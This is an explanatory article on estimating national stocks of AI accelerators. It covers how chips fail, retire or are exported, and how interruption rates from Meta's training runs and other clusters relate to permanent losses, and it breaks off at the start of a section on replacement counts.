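# Failure, service life and retirement of AI chips in estimates of national stocks

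## Why is the number of chips sold not the number a country still holds?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Governments treat these chips as strategic goods, and analysts have tried for some years to estimate how many each country has. Most start by adding up the chips that companies sold to a country or that its own factories made. That total never falls, but the number of usable chips in the country can, because some chips break beyond repair and owners ship others abroad.

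### What counts as one chip

An accelerator combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware.) A manufacturer mounts the package on a board to make a module, and a server maker combines several modules with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. H100 servers usually hold eight GPUs. The most common form for the later Blackwell generation is a rack of 72, according to Epoch AI. Operators then connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster inside a data center. The switches, host processors and cooling equipment are part of the rack or the building, so a switch failure can stop a job without damaging any accelerators.

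The word "GPU" can refer to a single die or to a whole package. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package holds two, so Epoch AI reads the figure as 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. The package with its memory is the sensible unit for a national count, since that is what buyers pay for.

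### Chips and capacity

Chips differ enormously in power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is to take the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform, divide it by the figure for an Nvidia H100, and multiply by the number of chips. For a mixed stock the results add up:

capacity = Σ (number of chips of type *i*) × (peak speed of type *i* ÷ peak speed of an H100)

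Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Counting chips and measuring their computing capacity can give very different pictures of the same purchases. Nvidia designed the H800, and later the much slower H20, to comply with successive American export rules for China. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, each equivalent to one H100, and about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent in total to about 224,000 H100s. They therefore bought nearly thirteen times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s provided less than twice the capacity. National shares also depend on the measure used. 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs-based estimates, put China at about 18% of the world's AI chips by number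 and about 10% by computing power.

The number of chips and their total computing power also change at different speeds. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Once losses are counted, the two measures can even move in opposite directions. By ChinaTalk's conversion rates, an A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, is worth about 0.32 of an H100, and a B200, from the Blackwell generation, is worth about 2.5. A country that scraps 100,000 A100s and imports 20,000 B200s therefore ends up with 80,000 fewer chips but roughly 18,000 more H100-equivalents. A loss rate of 5% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to chips or capacity, and which generation the lost chips came from.

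The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's specification sheet, and it undervalues chips like the H20, which has slow arithmetic but unusually fast memory access. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, the work of running a finished model for users.

### The stock equation

A country's stock is the set of accelerators that exist there and could be run, whether or not anyone has switched them on. It changes from one period to the next in a simple way:

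stock now = stock before + chips made or imported − chips permanently lost − chips sent abroad

or, in symbols,

S(t) = S(t−1) + A(t) − L(t) − X(t)

Suppose a country starts the year with 500,000 accelerators, imports 200,000, loses 10,000 to failures that can't be repaired and exports 30,000. It ends the year with 660,000, but an analyst who only adds purchases gets 700,000. If the next year brings the same flows, the country has 820,000 and the analyst counts 900,000, so the error doubles from 40,000 to 80,000. The error accumulates because sales data don't record when chips fail or leave the country.

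The equation omits several events that look like losses but don't reduce the national stock. A chip in a warehouse still exists and could run if someone plugged it in. This is fairly common, since buyers may wait for a building or a grid connection. A chip that one domestic company sells to another stays in the country. A retired chip, which its owner has decided to take out of service, remains in the stock until somebody scraps it or ships it abroad. A faulty chip that a technician repairs also remains in the stock.

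Even additions to a country's stock are hard to measure. Official sales figures omit smuggling, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Vendors also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI notes may be a server assembler, and the chips may then take weeks or months to enter use.

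Exports may be a worse problem, because the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade can differ widely. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China's customs figures for 2024–25 showed $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia's showed only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Anyone relying on Malaysia's figures would still count many servers in the Malaysian stock after they had left the country.

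American cloud companies also build data centers in other countries, and Chinese companies rent computing power overseas. An accelerator in Johor that a Beijing laboratory uses over the network counts toward Malaysia's stock, though it may well matter more to China's AI industry. An estimate of the computing power a country can access, such as ChinaTalk's, is therefore different from an estimate of the computing power located there.

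### One chip, three lives

The life of an AI chip can mean three things. Physical life is how long the chip keeps working. Economic life is how long the chip earns more than it costs to run, including what the owner could have earned by using the same power and space for something else. Accounting life, which company filings call "useful life", is the number of years over which a company spreads the purchase price in its books.

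A cloud company might buy an A100 at the start of 2022 for $12,000, a price within the range Epoch AI estimates for that period. If its accountants depreciate the chip over four years, at $3,000 a year, its book value will be zero by the start of 2026. If they depreciate it over six years, at $2,000 a year, the same chip will still be on the books at $4,000 on that date.

By early 2025 the company is short of electricity. The A100 still earns more than its power costs, but it uses power that could run a B200, which does roughly three times as much computation per watt, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). For this owner, the A100's economic life therefore ends after three years, a year before it is fully depreciated. The company sells it to a university in the same country that has spare power but can't afford a B200. Its second economic life there lasts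 until, say, 2030, when it develops a fault that nobody can fix, ending a physical life of eight years.

This chip enters the national stock in 2022 and leaves it in 2030. The events of 2025 and 2026 matter to the company but do not change the stock. If the buyer had been a university abroad, the chip would have left the stock in 2025 as an export, even though it still worked.

Some published "lifespans" measure none of these three. Epoch AI looked at how long developers keep using a chip design to train frontier models, the largest and most advanced of their day. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median time from the design's release to its last such use was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. This period starts when the design is released, which may be years before a particular chip is sold, and ends when frontier training moves to newer hardware. Epoch AI notes that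 chips stay in wide use after that, so subtracting every chip older than 3.9 years from a national stock would exclude many working chips.

### Who needs the number

Export-control analysts need to know how many chips a country still holds because they judge each new sale against what the buyer already has. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, argued against letting three Chinese firms receive more than 1.3 million H20s, partly because the order would more than double China's existing stock of that chip. Losses hardly affect this comparison, since Nvidia only began shipping the H20 in February 2024 and few can have worn out before the order. They would matter more to a comparison with the A100s that China bought between 2020 and 2022. ChinaTalk wants a credible total for a broader purpose, to find out how well the controls are working. An analyst who ignores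 dead chips will overstate China's stock and make the controls look less effective than they are.

The other users are mostly hypothetical for now. Some researchers have proposed international agreements to restrict certain kinds of AI development, and states would want to check that the others were complying. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses nuclear arms control as its model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons report how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors check the reports against what they find on site.

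Baker then outlined how the same duty might apply to chips, to show that such accounts could be verified, but expressly did not propose it as policy. Each state would tell an international organization which cutting-edge AI chips are on its territory, and give each chip's location, technical specifications and unique identifier. The state would also keep this information up to date and report its chip-making machines. Data-center-quality chips would be legal only in production plants, data centers, storage sites and chip-destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. An inspector could pick identifiers at random from a site's list and ask to see those chips.

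Baker argues that a state takes a risk by filing a detailed false list of its chips. If it declares a figure for each site, a rival can expose the lie by visiting one of them, whereas disproving a false national total requires knowing about many sites. Enriching uranium to weapons grade also scatters particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, but Baker sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

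A register of this kind applies the stock equation to each chip, which makes the loss term politically sensitive. Suppose sales records show that a million accelerators entered a country, and its government declares 900,000. The other 100,000 may have failed, left the country or been moved to an undeclared data center. If inspectors have no independent estimate of how many chips normally fail over a given period, they can't tell whether 100,000 is plausible wear or a very large hidden cluster.

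Public estimates are little help in working out how many of the chips sold a country still holds. Epoch AI writes of its sales database, "We do not explicitly account for chip retirements," and its methodology also leaves out failures for simplicity. The chip ownership figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) build on the same cumulative sales. ChinaTalk notes that its total ignores chips that have burned out from use.

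Epoch AI's reason is that sales are growing quickly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that pace, the latest year would account for 60% of all the capacity ever sold and the latest two years for 84%, so even heavy losses among older chips would reduce the total only slightly. This is a good argument about the world's capacity while sales are growing quickly. It is weaker for a single country whose purchases have slowed, because that country's chips are older on average, and weaker still for a count of chips, in which an old A100 counts as much as a new B200. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk gives a figure for L.

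## How do AI accelerators fail?

The loss term in the stock equation covers only chips that fail beyond repair, but most hardware errors in a data center are much milder. A transient error happens once and leaves the hardware intact. For example, background radiation can flip a bit in the small, fast memories on the logic die. NVIDIA (2023) advises customers to expect a low level of such errors even from healthy hardware. A recoverable fault stops a chip until somebody resets it, fixes a connection or lets the hardware switch to a spare part. A permanent fault is a lasting physical defect, though it may cause problems only at certain temperatures or voltages. These categories overlap, since a few memory cells can fail permanently while the chip as a whole recovers.

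Many events in error logs do not lead to the loss of a chip. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes how Meta checks its research servers every five minutes and takes one out of service if it has an uncorrectable memory error or a broken link. The server returns to service once it is fixed and passes all its checks.

### The logic die and its memory

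The logic die contains billions of transistors joined by microscopic metal wires. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the die's permanent faults to manufacturing defects that testing missed, weak spots that fail early in use, and ageing. Wires age mostly through electromigration, in which the current slowly pushes metal atoms along until the wire thins and breaks. In a transistor, charge builds up around the thin insulator beneath the gate and slows its switching (bias temperature instability). Fast-moving electrons can also damage the insulator (hot-carrier injection), and in time it may start to conduct (dielectric breakdown).

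Higher voltage speeds up transistor damage. Heat speeds up electromigration and most transistor damage. Load matters mainly because a busy chip runs hotter and carries more current.

An ageing chip usually fails gradually. As its transistors slow down, some signals arrive too late, at first only at particular voltages and clock speeds. Lowering the clock speed gives those signals more time, so the chip may still be usable. Tyagi and colleagues add that AI training stresses hardware enough to expose defects that factory stress tests would probably miss.

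The high-bandwidth memory beside the die is built from stacks of thin memory dies, with vertical wires through the silicon and tiny solder bumps between the layers. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) explains that this construction makes manufacturing defects more likely, and that heating and cooling put the stack under mechanical stress. Some of the stack's driver circuits also run at raised voltage, which wears them out faster. One bad driver in HBM3, the generation in the H100, can corrupt 32 bits in a single read, but the memory's built-in error correction can repair only 16.

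Ko and colleagues cite a Huawei study that found a mean of 35 errors per device per month in HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. ByteDance's ordinary server memory had 0.07, about 500 times fewer. Ko and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't controlled, because faster memory encounters the same permanent fault more often. The ratio also compares errors, so it doesn't mean that 500 times as many stacks fail.

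A technician can swap a dead memory module in an ordinary server in minutes, but an accelerator's memory stacks sit inside its package, so if one dies, the owner may have to replace the whole accelerator. Newer chips may also have more memory errors. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found more frequent memory errors per GPU in H100s than in A100s on Delta, a University of Illinois system. They attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory, and suspect that lower signaling voltage and trapped heat contribute.

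### Packages, boards and links

Silicon, solder and circuit boards expand by different amounts when heated, so each cycle of heating and cooling strains the solder joints, and repeated cycles can eventually crack them. For this kind of failure, the number and size of the temperature swings matter more than the average temperature. A chip that trains a model continuously for months may therefore strain its solder less than one that alternates between heavy use and idling, even if the constant heat ages its transistors faster.

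A cracked joint or loose contact can make a GPU "fall off the bus", meaning the server can no longer communicate with it. Cui and colleagues list loose connections and contacts worn by thermal cycles as common causes. If the fault is in the connector, a technician may only need to reseat the module.

Power delivery is another weak point. Regulators on the board supply the die with low voltage at very high current, so they also heat up under heavy load. A separate unit on the GPU controls voltage and clock speed. If communication between it and the rest of the chip fails, the job usually crashes, though this doesn't mean the chip has permanently failed. On Delta's A100s, 88% of these communication errors led to memory access errors.

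The links between accelerators, such as Nvidia's NVLink, attach a checksum to each packet of data and resend any packet that arrives damaged. According to Cui and colleagues, persistent link errors come from faulty GPUs, faulty connectors or careless installation. A GPU with a broken link may still be able to do work that fits on one chip.

Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019, had several of these problems. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reported that the new machine completed only 92–93% of its stress tests, when it needed 95%. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) describes three rounds of repair work on its 18,688 GPUs, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards, which had failing resistors, a cheap part that can disable the whole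 processor.

Titan also provides some of the best field evidence on heat. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and the air was warmer near the top. Min, Hong and colleagues found that GPUs in the top cage tended to fail sooner (*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, 2023). Height had a stronger effect on lost connections than on memory errors. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same records, shows the same pattern. Two data centers with identical chips could therefore have rather different loss rates, depending on how well each cools them.

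### One memory error, step by step

Suppose a row of memory cells in an H100 begins to fail. At first, a single bit comes back wrong. The memory stores extra check bits with the data, known as an error-correcting code, which can locate and fix one wrong bit, so the program continues with the right value.

When two bits in the same piece of data are wrong, the error-correcting code can detect the error but can't repair it. The GPU's driver software then terminates the program that was using the data, to stop the error from spreading, and marks the affected page of memory as unusable. Other programs on the GPU normally keep running. NVIDIA introduced this containment with the A100. On earlier generations, an uncorrectable error affected every program running on the GPU.

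At the next reset, the hardware replaces the bad memory row with a spare, which is called row remapping, and the page becomes available again. The replacement lasts for the rest of the GPU's life, according to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*. Operators have to clear a server of work before resetting it, which can take far longer than the reset itself. One such recovery on Delta took 19 hours.

GPU memory is divided into many banks, each with enough spares to replace eight rows that have uncorrectable errors. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* (RMA is "return merchandise authorization", permission to send a product back), the GPU raises a failure flag when a ninth row in one bank goes bad, when a row that it has already remapped fails again, or after 512 remappings in total. NVIDIA's example of a healthy GPU has 640 banks, so nine bad rows in one bank can trigger the flag while thousands of spares in other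 banks remain unused. If NVIDIA's diagnostic tool confirms the failure, the GPU qualifies for replacement.

Even then, the chip may still be usable. According to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*, some Blackwell GPUs can swap a whole memory channel for a spare after two remappings in the same bank. NVIDIA permanently disables faulty channels on certain GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to avoid unnecessary returns, and these GPUs then go back to normal work. With older drivers, these repaired GPUs failed attestation, a check that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, because their hardware no longer matched what the software expected. An inspector relying on such checks could mistake a repair for tampering.

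### Chips that give wrong answers

Some faults cause silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error. Error-correcting codes protect the memory well, but much of the logic has no such protection.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-center GPU, one at a time, while it ran 63 small test programs. Many faults had no effect, but about 25,000 cases produced silent errors and 28,000 ended in a detected error or a hang. Software often detects corruption by checking for infinities and "not a number" values, but these made up only 1% of the corrupted values. About half were zeros, and most of the rest were ordinary-looking numbers.

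A single calculation error may do little harm to a training run. Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in 7,664 training runs and found that language models tolerate rare errors, though faults in some circuits can ruin a run even at moderate rates. The size of the first error doesn't reliably predict the damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that some large deviations fade as training continues, while other errors bias later updates and leave the model permanently worse.

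An operator may retire a chip that miscalculates even if it still switches on and runs at full speed. In large training runs the accelerators combine their results, so one faulty chip can corrupt the work of thousands. Meta (2025) considers further training risky until engineers have found and isolated the faulty chip. They may have to rerun the job on smaller and smaller groups of machines, and the fault might not reappear, since it can depend on the data, voltage, clock speed and temperature. Some chips start to miscalculate only as they age, after months of passing tests, so Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.

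Meta puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices but gives no time period, so the figure can't serve as an annual loss rate. Chips with these faults are also hard to classify in a national count because they could still run, and a less demanding owner might accept occasional errors or do each calculation twice to catch them.

### From failure rates to surviving chips

To turn failures into a stock estimate, an analyst needs to know how the risk changes with age. The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate at which chips of age t fail, counted only among those still working. The survival function, S(t), is the share of a cohort still working at age t, and it follows from the hazard:

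S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

For many products, a graph of the hazard against age looks like a bathtub. It starts high as defective units fail, stays low for most of the product's life, and climbs again when parts wear out. Reliability engineers often describe one part of this curve with the Weibull function:

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

Here η is the age by which about 63% of the cohort has failed, and β determines how the hazard changes with age. If β is below 1, the hazard falls with age, as it does when weak chips fail first. If β equals 1, the hazard is constant, and an old chip that still works is no more likely to fail next year than a new one. If β is above 1, the hazard rises with age, as it does with wear. No single value of β produces the full bathtub curve, in which the hazard falls, levels off and then rises.

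Operators often report a mean time to failure, which Kokolis and colleagues define as total operating time divided by the number of failures. If the failure rate is constant over time, the annual rate is the 8,760 hours in a year divided by this mean. For example, if 10,000 chips run for a year and 100 fail, the mean time to failure is about 876,000 hours, or 100 years, and the annual rate is 1%. These chips were observed for only a year, so the result doesn't mean that a chip will last a century.

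If 1% of the surviving chips fail each year, about 94% (0.99⁶) are left after six years. At 9% a year, a rate that some people derive from interruptions to a Meta training run, about 57% (0.91⁶) are left. Over those six years, a cohort of a million chips would lose about 60,000 at the lower rate and more than 430,000 at the higher one.

Both calculations assume a constant failure rate. The table below shows four hypothetical cohorts that each lose 2% of their chips in the first two years and then follow Weibull curves with different values of β.

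| β | Failed by end of year 2 | Share of survivors failing in year 7 | Still working after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 93% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% | 78% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 42% |

An analyst with only the two-year total couldn't tell these cohorts apart. The exact timing of the early failures would help only a little, because there are few of them and a different kind of wear may not have begun yet.

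Min and colleagues studied 19,319 GPUs on Titan, of which 1,127 failed by losing their connection and 3,093 through memory errors. Many of the failures clustered around three and a half years. The curve they fitted to the lost connections corresponds to a β of about 5, which means that only around 6% of such failures in the first three and a half years happen in the first two, so a two-year study would have missed nearly all of them.

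These numbers can't simply be applied to an H100, because the resistor problem was specific to Titan's boards and Titan's GPUs are much older than today's accelerators. Ostrouchov and colleagues found that even the replacement GPUs installed in Titan from 2016 onward failed in a different pattern. Nvidia only began shipping the H100 in late 2022, so no H100 has yet reached its seventh year.

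## What does the 9% failure rate from Meta's training run measure?

The 9% annual rate in the survival example comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 language models. Meta trained the largest of them on up to 16,384 H100s and classified every stop over a period of 54 days. The job stopped 466 times. Maintenance and configuration changes that Meta had planned caused 47 of these interruptions, and the other 419 were unexpected. Meta put 148 of those down to a "faulty GPU" and 72 to high-bandwidth memory. The 9% uses only these two categories:

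(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.091

16,384 GPUs running for 54 days add up to about 2,420 GPU-years, so 220 interruptions in that time come to 9.1 per hundred GPUs per year. Meta's paper doesn't include this calculation or report how many of the affected GPUs were returned to service and how many were beyond repair.

The failure rate depends on which rows of the table are counted. Including Meta's four smaller GPU categories, among them errors in the die's own fast memory and six cases of silent data corruption, raises the count to 268 and the rate to 11%. Counting all 419 unexpected interruptions gives 17%, although 54 of them were software bugs and 35 were problems with network switches and cables. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses an average of one failure every 50,000 hours for an H100, which is almost exactly the rate for all 419 interruptions.

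*TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through interruptions, puts the Llama 3 job's mean time to failure at 2.7 hours. The job's unexpected interruptions came 3.1 hours apart on average, so the 2.7-hour figure seems to count planned interruptions, such as firmware upgrades, as failures too.

The number of GPUs in the formula is uncertain. Meta writes that it used "up to" 16,384, and it lists one training configuration with 8,192. If Meta used that configuration for part of the 54 days, the rate per GPU was higher than 9%. The GPUs were fairly new, since Meta published in July 2024, less than two years after the first H100s shipped.

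### How a stopped job became a dead chip

An interruption count can overstate chip losses, because resetting the GPU or reseating a connector often returns it to service. A GPU with an intermittent fault may also stop the job several times before anyone identifies it, and each stop adds to the count.

The count can also miss GPUs that die while their server is waiting as a spare or that fail a test before the job starts, because neither kind of failure stops the job. Permanent losses could therefore in principle exceed 9%, though the overcounting is probably the larger error. Meta needed significant manual intervention to get the job running again only three times in the 54 days, but technicians may have replaced any number of GPUs later.

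News reports soon blurred the distinction between interruptions and failures. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* used Meta's term, "interruptions", but also described the result as one failure every three hours. In *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, Shilov wrote for Tom's Hardware that the cluster had "experienced 419 failures". The Data Center Dynamics article also repeated an error in Meta's table, which lists the 148 faulty-GPU interruptions as 30.1% of the total, although 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.

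Later in 2024, Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* used the interruptions to estimate an "annualized failure rate of these processors" of around 9%, or about 27% over three years, assuming GPUs and memory continued to fail at Meta's rate. In December 2025, AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* omitted that condition and reported that a Meta study "found an annual failure rate of 9 percent". The article was about critics who think technology companies' accounts assume too long a life for their chips.

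### Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs

Meta has since published a second table of this kind. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 unexpected interruptions to a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It reports an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day from all causes.

To compare this with the 9%, an analyst has to convert servers into GPUs. Servers in the Llama 3 cluster held eight each. If the same is true here, 1,000 servers hold 8,000 GPUs and suffer about 840 interruptions a year, or 10.5 per hundred GPUs. High-bandwidth memory caused 155 of the 678 interruptions (22.9%) and faulty GPU compute caused 50 (7.4%), so the rate for these two categories is:

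2.3 ÷ 8,000 × 365 × (155 + 50) ÷ 678 ≈ 0.032

This 3.2% a year is a derived figure that Meta doesn't publish. The conversion uses eight GPUs per server, but Salpekar and colleagues don't state the number, and with four the rate would be twice as high. The table below applies the same conversion to the other causes.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 run: count | Per 100 GPUs per year (derived) | 32,000-GPU run: count | Per 100 GPUs per year (derived, eight GPUs per server) |
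|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, or faulty GPU compute | 148 | 6.1 | 50 | 0.8 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 3.0 | 155 | 2.4 |
| PCIe devices | no such category | – | 122 | 1.9 |
| Communication timeouts | 7 | 0.3 | 61 | 0.9 |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical errors | 6 | 0.2 | 37 | 0.6 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 2.2 | 48 | 0.7 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 1.4 | 36 | 0.6 |
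| Everything else | 97 | 4.0 | 169 | 2.6 |
| All causes | 419 | 17.3 | 678 | 10.5 |

Memory is now the leading cause, but mainly because the other GPU problems declined. Per GPU, memory interruptions fell by about a fifth between the two runs, while interruptions from faulty GPUs fell almost eightfold. Some of that drop may come from a change in categories, since some GPU problems were counted under PCIe, the standard connection between a server's main processor and its other devices, including GPUs and storage drives. Salpekar and colleagues write that some of the PCIe problems came from drives with a firmware bug and others from GPUs that reported memory or parity errors, but they don't give the split. If all 122 PCIe problems involved GPUs, the comparable rate would be about 5% instead of 3%.

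Salpekar and colleagues credit the improvement to earlier work on specific failure modes and to "the aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Fixing a failure mode may well save chips, but isolating a faulty GPU only prevents further interruptions. If engineers remove a GPU after it stops the job once instead of five times, the number of interruptions falls by four, but the cluster still loses that GPU. Meta could have removed more GPUs than before while its interruption rate fell. The decline from 9% to 3% is therefore poor evidence that H100s now last three times as long.

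A few machines can inflate the count of interruptions. Meta traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, an average of more than five each. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters in a model with two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and engineers used the parameters' position in the model to find the server that held them. Meta now also looks for such servers by running the same short training job several times and checking whether the results match.

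The rate can differ a lot even within one company. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a job with 100,000 GPUs. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the same number of GPUs in eight-GPU servers would have one about every 50 minutes. One every 18 minutes is about 29 interruptions per hundred GPUs per year, nearly three times the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

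### Other clusters count differently

Data from Meta's older research clusters show especially clearly why it is risky to treat such figures as counts of dead chips. Kokolis and colleagues studied two of these clusters over 11 months: RSC-1, with about 16,000 A100s, and RSC-2, with about 8,000. Researchers shared both clusters and ran about four million jobs on them, most of them small. RSC-1 handled general machine learning, including language models, while RSC-2 mostly ran vision work.

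Kokolis and colleagues calculated their main failure rate only from jobs with more than 128 GPUs. They counted a failure if the scheduling software reported a faulty server, or if a job crashed and a critical health check had gone off between ten minutes before the job ended and five minutes after. This gave 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on RSC-1 and 2.34 on RSC-2. With eight GPUs per server, these rates come to about 30 and 11 failures per hundred GPUs per year. The causes include broken network links and unreachable file systems, so treating the rates as chip losses would wrongly imply that nearly a third of RSC-1's A100s died each year.

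The monthly average on RSC-1 ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a single year. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and bad network links on a handful of servers drove the rate up in the summer of 2024. Between those periods, Meta added a health check for file-system problems, and these then became a leading cause of recorded failures. Kokolis and colleagues note that a new check tends to raise the apparent failure rate because it reveals problems that were probably there already. A 54-day sample from RSC-1 could have produced almost any rate within this range, depending on when it was taken.

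Interruptions do carry some information about the hardware. Operators swapped out GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1 as on RSC-2, close to the ratio between the clusters' failure rates, and Kokolis and colleagues suspect that RSC-1's heavier workloads explain both differences. But they give only the ratio of swap rates, not the rates themselves, so readers can't calculate the number of interruptions per replaced GPU from their paper.

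They also searched for "lemon nodes", servers that repeatedly crash jobs although the usual checks and repairs find nothing wrong. They found 40 across the two clusters. A GPU was the root cause in only 28% of the cases they could classify, ordinary memory modules in 21% and PCIe faults in 15%. After they removed these servers, the share of large jobs that failed dropped from 14% to 4%.

The most detailed record of individual faults comes from a much smaller and newer cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, covers 504 B200s in 63 servers that trained a Korean language model in late 2025. Normally 60 servers trained the model and three were spares. Over 55 days the company recorded 17 failure events, seven of them without an error code, including cases where training slowed down. Counting each affected server separately gave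 21 failures, and counting training runs that ended abnormally gave 23.

Of the 21 server-level failures, Lablup classed 13 as GPU hardware failures. Scaled up to a year, that is about 17 failures per hundred GPUs, although with only 13 events, chance could easily have halved the number or raised it by half. Ten of the 13 came with an error code from the GPU's driver. Those ten occurred on seven servers, one of which failed three times and another twice on the same day. The only remedies Lablup lists for these codes are restarts and resets.

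Lablup describes in detail the replacement of one GPU that had raised no error code. The GPU's memory had been repairing itself with spare rows, slowly at first and then much faster, until it had used 254 of them. Eventually the server could no longer detect the GPU, and technicians replaced it. This cluster's error log therefore included several GPUs that returned to service but omitted one that was failing.

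Operators also kept some servers out of the large training sessions. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the exclusions, often because they were suspected of slowing the others down. Operators usually excluded a server by giving it a small job of its own, so it stayed on and could still run. Lablup warns that the exclusions reflect a mix of confirmed faults, poor performance and precaution.

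### Why operators remove chips that still work

In conventional large-scale training, all the GPUs work in sync. They exchange results after every step, about every 20 seconds in Meta's largest jobs. If one GPU drops out, the rest have to wait, and the whole job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Larger jobs therefore fail more often. On Meta's research clusters, a job with eight GPUs ran for 47.7 days on average between failures, while one with 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. Writing from NVIDIA's perspective in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, Hoffman and Smith (2026) say that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% is "a daily guarantee".

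This is why companies that train large models measure and publish interruptions. They use the number to decide how often to save checkpoints and how many spares to keep. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) treats the supply of spares at Meta as a separate design problem. For these purposes, it hardly matters whether the GPU that stopped the job is dead or needs a reset.

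It also makes operators quick to remove suspect hardware. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an openly documented language model on 60 servers with 480 GPUs, with four more servers in reserve. Hardware trouble came up almost every week. Each time, the team immediately replaced the failed server with a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. Meta's rule for its research clusters was that a bad server should never cause a second job to fail.

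A rough calculation shows how strict the operator of a large training run can reasonably be about GPU failures. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. A ten-minute stall wastes almost 17,000 GPU-hours, or nearly two years of one GPU's work. A GPU that causes such a stall more than about once every two years therefore wastes more computation than it contributes. The same GPU could still be useful to someone who runs small jobs and can restart one occasionally, so it still belongs in the national stock.

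The pressure to remove such chips may ease. Salpekar and colleagues' method divides a job into groups of several thousand GPUs, so that when one GPU fails, only its group has to restart while the others keep running. In their tests with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. A failure that no longer stops the whole job may not be counted as an interruption, so the published rates could fall even if chips fail as often as before.

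## How many chips are permanently lost each year?

The number of chips that operators replace is a better estimate of the loss term in the stock equation than the number of interruptions, but operators rarely publish replacement counts. One public count for the A100 and H100, from the University of Illinois system Delta, covers six GPUs.

### Six replacements on Delta

Delta has 448 A100s and 608 H100s, which researchers at universities across the United States use for scientific computing and machine learning. Cui and colleagues studied 895 days of A100 operation and 146 days of H100 operation, both ending in March 2025. During those periods, staff replaced four A100s because they no longer started up and two H100s because of uncorrectable memory errors and failed attempts to swap in spare memory rows.

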